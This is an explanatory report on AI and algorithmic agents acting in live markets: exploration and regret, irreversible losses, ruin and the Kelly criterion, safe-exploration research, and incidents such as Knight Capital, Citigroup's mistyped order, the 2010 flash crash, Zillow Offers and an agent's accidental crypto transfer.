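# Trial and Error by AI Agents in Live Markets: Trading, Pricing and Purchasing with Real Money

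## How software agents trade, set prices and buy, and what it means for them to learn by trying

An AI agent in a market is software that chooses and carries out actions, such as a trade, a price change or a purchase, without a person approving each one. The deployer is the person or firm that gives the agent money, accounts and permission to act, and the counterparty is whoever is on the other side of the deal. Programs have traded shares for decades, but now anyone with a brokerage account can hand the job to a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

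Some software agents only carry out instructions, while others have to find out what works. Much of what a seller or trader wants to know about a market can be learned only by acting in it. For example, a seller can charge a price and count the sales, and a trader can send a large order and watch how far the price moves. This is trial and error with real money, usually involving a stranger who doesn't know they are part of a trial.

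### From decision to settlement

A customer of Robinhood, a US retail brokerage, might tell an agent to "Buy $200 of Ford stock", an example from a demonstration of the firm's agents described in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). The agent turns the sentence into an order and sends it to the broker. According to Robinhood's *The Life of a Trade* (2021), the firm's clearing arm then routes the order to market makers, companies that stand ready to buy and sell. The order becomes a trade, with a fixed price and number of shares, when it meets a matching sell order or a market maker sells the shares itself.

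The shares and the cash have not moved yet. First, a clearing house, the National Securities Clearing Corporation, steps in between buyer and seller and must complete the trade if either side fails to pay or deliver. It nets out what each firm owes. Its sister company, the Depository Trust Company, then moves the shares from the seller's firm to the buyer's, while the firms' banks move the money. This final exchange is called settlement, and DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade* describes the sequence. Most US trades since 28 May 2024 settle one business day after the trade, according to *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*, a bulletin from staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator. A purchase made on Monday therefore settles on Tuesday, and the buyer has no right to cancel in the meantime.

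A price change in a shop has no counterparty at first. The new price is an offer to everyone who comes by, and it becomes a deal only when somebody buys. Amazon's *Automate pricing* describes a tool that changes prices by rule. The seller picks a rule, applies it to some products and sets a minimum price and, optionally, a maximum. Many sellers may list the same item, and Amazon displays one of their offers as the Featured Offer. When the price of that offer changes, the tool matches it, or goes above or below it by an amount the seller has chosen.

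The seller's money arrives later still. On the standard timing Micah_Amazon gives in *Understanding Account Level Reserves*, the funds for an item that sells on 1 January and reaches the customer on 6 January become available on 14 January. Amazon holds the money until then to cover refunds, claims and chargebacks (payments that a customer's bank takes back). So an agent that sets prices sees a sale at once but can't be sure of the profit for about two weeks.

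Robinhood (2026) offers a virtual credit card that agents can use to make purchases. In one of its examples, a bakery owner asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a custom cake for no more than $50. The agent compares prices, checks what is in stock and pays with the card. The owner sets a spending limit beforehand and decides whether each purchase will need approval. The merchant gets a promise of payment immediately, but the owner pays the card bill weeks later, so the deployer is committed well before the money moves, as in trading. The gap is longer for larger orders from suppliers, which tend to involve a purchase order, a delivery and an invoice.

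### Fixed rules, learning algorithms and language models

The simplest software in these markets follows a rule that a person wrote. In an example from Walmart's *Repricing during item setup*, a seller wants to keep an item competitive but priced between $23.99 and $49.99, and the system adjusts the price within those limits. Such a rule can respond to events, as Amazon's "Based on sales units" rule does. But sales don't change the rule itself, so in that sense the program doesn't learn from them.

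A learning algorithm keeps a running record, such as the average profit at each price, and uses a fixed formula to update it after every result. Its choices change as the record changes. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that such a program retains its history only as a handful of statistics (weights, averages and measures of confidence).

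In a language-model agent, by contrast, the weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) usually stay fixed during use, so profits and losses don't change them. The agent's goal comes from a prompt in ordinary language. It adapts only through the text it receives: the history of prices and earnings, notes it wrote earlier, and instructions that the deployer revises. In one set-up that Bichler and colleagues tested, the model reads a summary of the market and its previous notes, which are kept in a field named "plans_and_insights". It then assigns a probability to each possible price, and an ordinary program draws the next 25 prices from those probabilities. (Prices are drawn in blocks because a query to a language model costs far more than one step of a learning algorithm.) A deployer who clears the notes and the history gets the original model back.

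In practice, these kinds of agent overlap. Roberts describes a Robinhood feature called a "Loop", which lets a user have an agent check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, so it is close to a fixed rule combined with a language model.

### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, treat a shop's pricing as a "multi-armed bandit" problem. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several of them doesn't know how well each one pays and has to decide which arm to pull next. For a seller, each possible price is an arm. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best given what is already known, while exploration means taking an action partly to learn its result.

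Regret is the cost of learning, measured as what the best single choice would have earned if made every time, minus what the seller actually earned. If the best price brings in μ* per period on average, regret over T periods is T × μ* minus the seller's total. The seller can't calculate regret while learning, because the seller doesn't know μ*, but it can be used to compare methods from the outside.

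Suppose a shop buys mugs at $6 and can sell them at $10 or $12, for a profit of $4 or $6 each. If 30% of visitors would buy at $10 and 25% at $12, then $12 is the better price, with an average profit of $1.50 a visitor against $1.20. The seller doesn't know these rates, so it tries each price on 20 visitors. Seven buy at $10, for a profit of $1.40 a visitor, and three buy at $12, for $0.90. Results this far from the true averages are common in samples this small.

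A seller who only exploits will charge $10 from now on. Further sales will lower the average at $10 towards $1.20, but it will stay above $0.90, and the shop will gather no new data about $12. The shop therefore never corrects its mistake, which costs it $0.30 a visitor, or $3,000 over the next 10,000 visitors.

The shop can correct a mistaken first impression only by charging the price that looks worse. If it tries $12 on another 200 visitors and 25% of them buy, the average at $12 rises to about $1.45 and the shop switches to that price. If the first impression was right and only 15% buy, the test costs the shop about $60 compared with charging $10 throughout. Risking $60 to avoid losing $3,000 looks like a good deal, but that depends entirely on how many visitors are still to come, and a shop about to close would gain nothing from the test.

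Bandit algorithms decide how often to run such tests. The one that Hansen and colleagues study, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each price an index and charges whichever price has the highest. In its basic form:

index = average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of periods at that price, with profits scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for prices the seller has tried less often. It shrinks each time the seller uses the price and slowly grows while the seller uses others. In the mug shop, with each visitor as one period, the index is higher for $10 after the first 40 visitors. If people keep buying at $10 at the same rate, the index for $12 overtakes it after seven more visitors, and the shop tries $12 again. Hansen and colleagues note that, for a lone seller with stable demand, UCB is sure to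 find the best price eventually, and no other algorithm has lower regret in the long run.

Language-model agents have no such formula or guarantee. Whether they test an unpromising price depends on the prompt, the notes and the model's tendencies. Bichler and colleagues could explain the behaviour of one of their agents with a simple search rule that keeps most of the old plan, shifts weight towards prices that recently made money, and tests only a few higher prices.

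How much an agent needs to explore also depends on what it can see without acting. The mug seller never learns whether a visitor who walked out at $12 would have bought at $10. But a seller who can see a rival's price and knows how customers choose can work out what every other price would have earned. In the simulated markets of Bichler and colleagues, two learners with this information settled near competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while markets without any such learner typically took about 600,000.

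A small trader is often in an easier position because exchange prices are public. Bloomberg Law's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) opens with Jake Nesler, a software engineer whose home-built trading agent decided against buying Nvidia shares after their price jumped. Buying them would have lost an estimated $10,000 that week. Anyone can make that sort of estimate afterwards from the price record, without having placed the trade. This stops working once an order is big enough to move the price, an effect traders call market impact, because then, as with the mug seller, there is no record of what would have happened.

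### Why a live market is not a game that one can restart

Each test in a real shop uses up money, customers and time, whereas a program learning chess can lose a million games overnight and start the next one with all its pieces. Bichler and colleagues report that markets of bandit learners needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle. Hansen and colleagues give 15 minutes as an example of a period. At that pace, 100,000 periods take nearly three years and 10 million take about 285. Those markets had two learners that kept disturbing each other, and a lone seller with two prices would need far fewer periods. Even so, a firm seems unlikely to let such an algorithm start from nothing in a real shop.

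In a market, the profit from a price depends on what rivals charge, whereas a chess opponent can react but can't change how the game is scored. The standard bandit method ignores rivals' prices. A seller who tests a $12 price for mugs in a week when a competitor has run out will record unusually high profit at that price. Hansen and colleagues analyze two sellers who both make this error, each treating the effect of the other's price as random noise. In some conditions, the sellers' prices drift up to the level a monopolist would choose. This is one of several ways learning algorithms can reach high prices without any agreement.

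Rivals can also exploit an agent while it explores. In a study by Bichler and colleagues, language-model agents earned more than the slower learning algorithms they faced, partly by undercutting them during the long period when those algorithms were still trying out prices. Regret is also hard to define in such markets, because the price that would have done best against rivals' actual prices may not have done best if the rivals had seen it and responded.

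Conditions also change. Hansen and colleagues assume that demand stays the same throughout, and they acknowledge that this leaves out behavior such as stocking up during a discount or timing purchases strategically. If the assumption fails, the results of a price test are biased. A shop that learns in December that people will pay $12 for a mug doesn't know whether they will pay that in other months.

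### How far deployment had come by late 2026

The retail brokerage Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026, at first only for trading shares. On 29 September it announced a built-in agent for all of its roughly 29 million customers, running on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. By then, according to company figures in Roberts, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for outside agents, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day. That would be around 200 per account, so the count may well include more than completed trades. The built-in agent arrived more slowly than the announcement suggested. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, found that it was still rolling out on 2 November.

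Inskip opened funded accounts and connected them to Claude and ChatGPT where the brokers supported it. Seven of the 14 brokers that Inskip tests now run their own connections for AI agents, all launched in 2026. Some products sold as "agentic" don't involve an agent in the strict sense. In the version Interactive Brokers (2026) announced in June, Claude drafted the instructions and the client approved every trade. TradeStation also holds each order until the customer confirms it. By default, Robinhood requires approval for its built-in agent but not for outside agents.

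Bulusu (2026) reported in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* that in October the broker began to let connected AI systems submit orders without approval of each trade. To qualify, according to Inskip, a client must first make at least ten AI-drafted trades of $100 or more over two weeks, approving each one. After that, the agent may use only cash that the client has moved into a separate compartment, and it may not borrow or sell short.

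Shops seem to be further behind in using language models, although they routinely change prices by fixed rules. Bichler and colleagues mention vendors' designs in which an agent prepares price changes and a person approves them. For purchases, Robinhood's card already lets the owner waive approval within the spending limit.

Among the brokers, Public.com requires unusually little of the customer, who describes a strategy in plain language and confirms it once. The agent then runs unattended. According to the firm's disclosure, as relayed by Inskip, Public will not alert the customer before a transaction, will not wait for confirmation, and cannot reverse a trade after execution.

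## When a financial loss cannot be undone

Most rules about reversal deal with transactions, but the deployer cares about the money, and a trade that can't be reversed may lose very little. Even at a broker that never reverses trades, a customer whose agent has bought the wrong shares can usually sell them a minute later for nearly what they cost. The loss may be only a few cents a share.

A loss is irreversible, whatever its size, if nobody can rely on a cancellation, refund, court order or later action to restore the money. If an exchange cancels a mistaken $10 million trade the same afternoon, the money comes back, but $20 of cryptocurrency sent to a wrong address is normally gone for good. A fall in price alone doesn't make a loss irreversible, because shares that drop 20% may recover if nothing forces the owner to sell first.

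Irreversibility alone is no reason to avoid a test, because most irreversible losses are far smaller than ruin, a loss so large that the agent or its deployer can't continue. For example, a shop that spends $60 testing a higher price for mugs never gets that money back, and later profits don't restore it if they would have come anyway. But the shop stays in business and knows more about its customers.

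### Ways of reversing a transaction, and where they stop

Anyone can try to cancel an order before it is filled. An order to buy a heavily traded share at the market price fills in a fraction of a second, while an order for goods may stay open for days, depending on the supplier's terms.

A US stock exchange can cancel a completed trade as "clearly erroneous" if the price was obviously far from the market. Someone normally has to request this within 30 minutes. The decision depends on the price, so a mistaken trade at an ordinary price stands, as did most of the trades made by Knight Capital's faulty software in 2012.

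Card payments stay open to challenge for longer, often for months. The cardholder's bank can take a payment back if a thief used the card, or if the goods never arrived or were not as described, but not because the buyer chose badly. If a bakery's agent orders the wrong flour and the supplier delivers what was ordered, the bakery has little basis for a dispute. The owner could argue that the agent exceeded its instructions, but would probably struggle to call the purchase unauthorized after giving the agent the card.

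US investor insurance doesn't cover a trade that the customer never intended, as Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) explains. The scheme, SIPC, replaces assets that go missing when a brokerage fails, up to $500,000 per customer. Finder also read the disclosures of five platforms that offer trading agents, and all five put the risk of the agent's decisions on the customer.

That leaves the courts, which can sometimes release people from a contract made by mistake.

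### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned trades that two programs made with each other at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made those offers, so the program stopped working. Over the next six days the offers dwindled.

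Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, to trade with. The exchange's software valued their positions using the few offers that remained, calculated that the customers might be unable to repay, and began buying ether for them at the best price available. Soon the cheapest offers left were from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12. They didn't have that much, so their accounts went negative.

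Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". In a separate notice on its website, Quoine reserved the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it had not done enough to make users aware of the notice.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void for mistake, but four of the five judges disagreed. In their view the customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work, but were not mistaken about a term of the contract, since both programs had produced these prices exactly as designed. B2C2 would also have had to know, or at least have reason to know, about the mistake. Its program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so the judges looked at what its programmer knew from the writing of the code up to the trades. They found that he had neither foreseen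 these events nor set out to exploit them.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognized an error at once. B2C2's programmer did, and emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let the cancellation stand, but he accepted that a court might refuse to undo such a trade if the coins had already passed to an innocent buyer. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine acted.

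This is a hard case for the definition because Quoine did put the coins back. The customers' balances recovered, but Quoine became liable to B2C2 for breach of contract. The trial judge would not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much that this would have caused hardship, so B2C2 was left to claim damages. The cancellation moved the loss to someone else, and nobody could have relied on it beforehand.

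It is unclear how the majority's test would apply to a language-model agent, because the same prompt can produce different actions and no programmer chose the price. The trial judge expected the law to develop for programs that could be said to have a mind of their own.

### A mistaken gift and a shelf of unsold mugs

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger on X its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token while trying to send a small tip. Its builder, Nik Pash, described the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Pash had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and sending them to people who begged online.

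The session then crashed because the name of a tool call was longer than 200 characters, and the agent lost the conversation in which it had learned its balance. It recovered the habit from old messages, but not the balance. When a man asked for about $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens and checked its wallet only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought, and sent them to him.

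ForkLog and Finder put the tokens' paper value at about $250,000, the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) at $441,000, and Pash at roughly $450,000. The agent might not have been able to sell them for that much, because selling 5% of a new token's supply at once would probably have lowered the price sharply.

No bank or exchange could cancel the transfer, and only the recipient could have sent the tokens back. But the mistake made the agent famous, trading in the token surged, and each trade paid a fee into the agent's wallet. By the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000. The loss was still irreversible, because nobody could have counted on the publicity. It did not ruin the agent, which had other money and carried on. The agent wasn't trying to learn anything, so the transfer was not exploration, but a deliberate experiment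 with the same wallet would have been just as irreversible.

Unsold stock is a more ordinary problem. Suppose an agent orders 1,000 mugs at $6 each to find out whether a new design sells. The shop sells 400, the supplier won't take the rest back, and a clearance dealer offers $2 apiece. If the shop accepts, it recovers $1,200 of the $3,600 it paid for the other 600 and loses $2,400. It could wait for more customers instead, but it can't rely on them, and perishable stock such as cream would spoil.

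So a loss can be partly reversible, up to the amount somebody else will reliably pay for what was bought. A shop can change a bad price the next morning, but most of the loss on the mugs became unavoidable once it was too late to cancel the order, perhaps months before it appeared in the accounts.

### Why an average hides ruin

A deployer who accepts some irreversible losses needs to know whether they could add up to ruin, and the average return is a poor guide. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bet on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the stake and tails takes away 40%, so the average gain is 5% a round. A player starts with $100 and stakes everything each round.

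A win multiplies the player's money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6, so one of each, in either order, turns $100 into $90. The four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. They average $110.25, but three of the four are losses. Over a long game, a typical player wins about as often as they lose, so their money shrinks by about 5% per round (a factor of √0.9).

After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents and only about 14% of players are ahead. More than half of the average comes from the roughly one in 62,000 players who threw at least 71 heads. A simulation that averaged over enough runs would make this look like an excellent strategy, but a deployer gets only one run.

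The process is "non-ergodic", meaning that the average over many players differs from what one player gets over a long time. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, also learned a strategy for this game that lost money.

The player can fix the problem by staking less. The Kelly criterion, published in 1956, chooses the fraction f of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For this coin, that means maximizing

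½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

which gives f = 0.25. A player who stakes a quarter each time typically grows by about 0.6% a round. At a half, the typical player stands still, and above that the money shrinks.

The formula needs the true odds, but an agent that is still exploring can only estimate them. If it estimates that heads comes up 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a stake of 70%, and if the coin is actually fair, the agent will typically lose 1.4% a round. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) write in *KellyBench* that Bill Benter, who made a business of betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only part of the Kelly amount to allow for such errors.

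Agents can also fail to apply a rule they have already coded. Grady and colleagues ran five language models through a simulated season of football betting, five times each. Six of the 25 runs ended with no money left. In seven runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly rule for sizing bets but never used it when betting. One model, Kimi K2.5, accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better.

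Leverage means holding a position larger than the money put up for it, so a smaller price fall can wipe out a trader. A trader who puts up $1,000 to buy $5,000 of an asset has nothing left if the price falls 20%. A trader whose position is L times the money put up loses all of that money after a fall of 1/L. Lenders usually force a sale, called liquidation, before that point. If the lender sells when the trader's own money is down to 5% of the position's value, liquidation happens after a fall of (1/L − 0.05) / 0.95.

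| Leverage | Fall that uses up the trader's money | Fall that triggers liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 47% |
| 5 | 20% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |

If the price falls 16% and then fully recovers, an owner without debt has lost nothing, but the trader with fivefold leverage has about $210 left of the original $1,000 because the lender has already sold the position. The trader could be left with even less if the lender cannot sell at the quoted price. Quoine's two customers ended up owing more bitcoin than they had, although nothing unusual had happened in the wider market.

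### Exploring where some actions are traps

The mug shop could charge the wrong price for a while because it would still be in business to try another. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) studied the same kind of learning problem, except that the agent has a budget and must stop for good when the budget runs out. In the ordinary problem, a good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average amount lost to learning per round falls towards zero. Riou and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee this when ruin is permanent.

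Suppose an agent starts with $3 and each bet wins or loses $1. If it plays forever, it has about a 30% chance of going broke on a bet that wins 60% of the time, and about 55% on one that wins 55% of the time. If it goes broke while testing which bet is better, it loses all the profit it could have made later, and that loss is larger the longer the game would have lasted. Starting with $20 reduces the chances of going broke to about 0.03% and 1.8%. This is the basic reason for making a loss budget large relative to each trial.

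In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a plan safe if, whenever someone stops it, the agent could still return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, say 95%, given what it believes about the world. They use this definition because some mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter, can't be undone. Most exploration algorithms instead assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually recover from every mistake.

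They show that labelling individual actions as safe or unsafe isn't enough, because the same action can belong to both a safe plan and an unsafe one. Buying 100 shares once is harmless, but doing it a hundred times with borrowed money may cause a loss the agent can't recover from. A plan also isn't safe if a way back exists but the agent doesn't know which one to take. Finding out whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm instead uses a stricter condition, which is easier to check but may rule out some useful experiments.

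*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that starts with actions known to be safe and gradually tries others close to them. A trader could similarly increase the order size a little at a time. This works while the effect of an order changes smoothly with its size, but it can fail near a liquidation threshold, where one more small increase closes the whole position.

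*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more pessimistic result. It considers an agent whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible from its current situation, in any environment that a computer could simulate. If no course of action in the real environment earns close to the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to get itself destroyed, which the paper calls being "incapacitated".

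In the proof, an agent gives up on something after, say, ten tries. Everything it has seen so far is consistent with a world in which the eleventh try would bring maximum reward forever. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to try again. By the same argument, it must keep trying everything, including whatever could destroy it. If each attempt carries even a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

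Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Their agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. But this approach is only as safe as the mentor, so a trader who likes to trade with borrowed money would be a bad choice.

The theorem rules out a product that is certain to find the best strategy in any market while always keeping ruin possible and always avoiding it. Its assumption about rewards is plausible in markets, where no known strategy earns the maximum forever, and ruin remains possible for an agent that can borrow or stake everything. But the theorem doesn't show that trading agents will go bust, because no deployed agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy in every computable world. A bandit algorithm tries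 a fixed list of prices, and a language model may stop exploring after two attempts. Deployments also end, so the risk of ruin over a year matters more than the risk over unlimited time. And "incapacitated" sounds worse than it is, since a deployer may welcome an agent that can't bankrupt anyone.

The assumption that every mistake is recoverable roughly holds for a shop testing prices on a few visitors, but not for an agent that reinvests everything or trades with borrowed money. Baumann and colleagues add that rivals who are also learning can break ergodicity too. The safer methods also rest on assumptions. Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee depends on the agent's beliefs about how it can return to its earlier position, which in a market usually means selling to somebody. Riou and colleagues assume that the results of each option keep following the same pattern and that no single round can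 lose more than a fixed amount. A trader who pays in full for small purchases can meet the condition on losses, but Quoine's customers could not because they had borrowed.

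## Malfunctions, mistaken orders and wrong models: the main incidents

Software can lose a deployer's money in a market in at least four ways. In a malfunction, it does something nobody intended, as when a bug lists a $12 mug at 12 cents. In an input error, the software works but a person gives it the wrong instruction, for example by typing 0.12 instead of 12. With a wrong model, the software works as designed but relies on a false assumption about the market, as when a shop's software orders 1,000 mugs in January because its forecast uses December's demand. In a deliberate trial that fails, the shop charges $12 for a week to find out whether people will pay that price, and customers don't buy the mug.

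Only deliberate trials are exploration, but accounts of automated trading often fail to distinguish losses from these trials from those caused by malfunctions, mistaken orders and wrong models. The best-known incidents all belong to the last three groups. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 came from a malfunction, and Citigroup's in 2022 came from an input error. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash and the house-buying business Zillow Offers both relied on wrong models, though these two cases are harder to classify.

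### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to count the shares already traded for a customer and stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After that change, if anyone switched Power Peg on, it would not stop when the customer's order was complete.

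In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a program for retail orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg. Knight activated it with the same flag that had once activated Power Peg, a yes-or-no marker on an order. The firm installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag therefore activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

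On 1 August, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The eighth server then began sending orders for customers and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to SMARS, so the orders kept going out after the account had passed it. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources and they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and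 fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. (An SEC press release (2013) describes the 4 million as orders, but the legal document counts them as completed trades and gives the number of orders only as "millions".) Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost over $460 million.

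The two sides were of similar size, so a general rise or fall in share prices would have cost Knight fairly little. Most of the loss probably came from market impact, because a firm that pushes a price up by buying and then has to sell will usually get back less than it paid. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

The Knight incident was a malfunction. It began when a technician made a mistake installing the software, but the customers' orders were correct and nobody at Knight wanted the extra trades.

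In October 2011, Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test to generate live quotes on Monday morning. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC criticized it for not considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The larger 2012 loss caused Knight serious capital problems, and in July 2013 its parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm.

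The Lobstar Wilde agent's accidental gift was also a malfunction, though a thousand times smaller. In both cases the software kept acting without a correct record of its position.

### Citigroup's mistyped order, 2 May 2022

*Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes how a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. On the order screen, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the basket's value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to about $444 billion.

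The trader checked the value before going on, but a price feed was down that morning and the software had substituted a price of −1. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't look at them.

The system then produced 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the financial soundness of British banks, classes 65 of them as hard blocks, which traders can't override. The trader overrode all the others without scrolling down. A last window showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

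Citigroup's algorithm was set to spread the order over the rest of the day in small slices, and further controls suspended most of the order once selling had begun. The bank therefore sold only $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the amount that reached the algorithm, before the trader cancelled. Even so, within five minutes an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

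The staff responsible for watching orders did not catch the mistake. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts for unusually large orders while it called other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. The trader noticed the mistake first, at 9:07, 11 minutes after the order was placed, when a separate risk screen showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. Cancelling the order took several attempts. Another team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the order was cancelled.

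A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had not. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage, was too loose. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million, more than it had lost on the trades.

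The cause was a mistaken order rather than a malfunction. The software carried out the order as entered, and it would have done no harm if the trader had put 58 million in the right field. The failed price feed and the unreadable list of warnings only explain why the mistake got through.

### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

In the flash crash, US share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The official account is a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

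The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. This rule is reasonable if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but much of the buying came from intermediaries, who buy in order to sell again soon afterwards. The same contract can pass between several of them, adding to the volume each time. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the program was trying to sell 75,000.

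By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. The disruption lasted longer in individual shares and funds, partly because many small investors had left instructions to sell automatically if a price fell far enough. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

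The selling program did what its owner had asked, and the owner had entered the amount it meant to sell. The program belongs with the wrong models because it was built on the false assumption that trading volume measures how much a market can absorb. Chilton (2010), writing in *Crash Cart* as a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit" for the crash, because bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the market all day and buyers were already scarce. The other programs don't seem to have malfunctioned either. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the fastest traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it.

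### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell, relying on software to forecast their sale prices. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business (Zillow, 2021). Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected. The difficulty was in forecasting prices six months or more ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

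Zillow had to wait until it resold a home to check its price forecast, whereas a program that buys shares can compare its forecast with the market price a second later. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to figures it gave investors, which Michigan Public (2021) reported. At that pace, it would take more than nine months to sell what it had bought in three. Zillow therefore could not yet check most of the prices it paid that summer against resale prices. It was also short of capacity for renovating and reselling homes, which delayed this feedback because it could not learn what buyers would pay for a house that was still waiting for a builder.

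Other signs were available sooner. Growth in home sales slowed sharply after May 2021 in the price range where Zillow seems to have bought the most homes, according to Bank of America data cited by Fortune (2021). Bisnow, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that its competitors Opendoor and Offerpad began to cut their purchases that summer.

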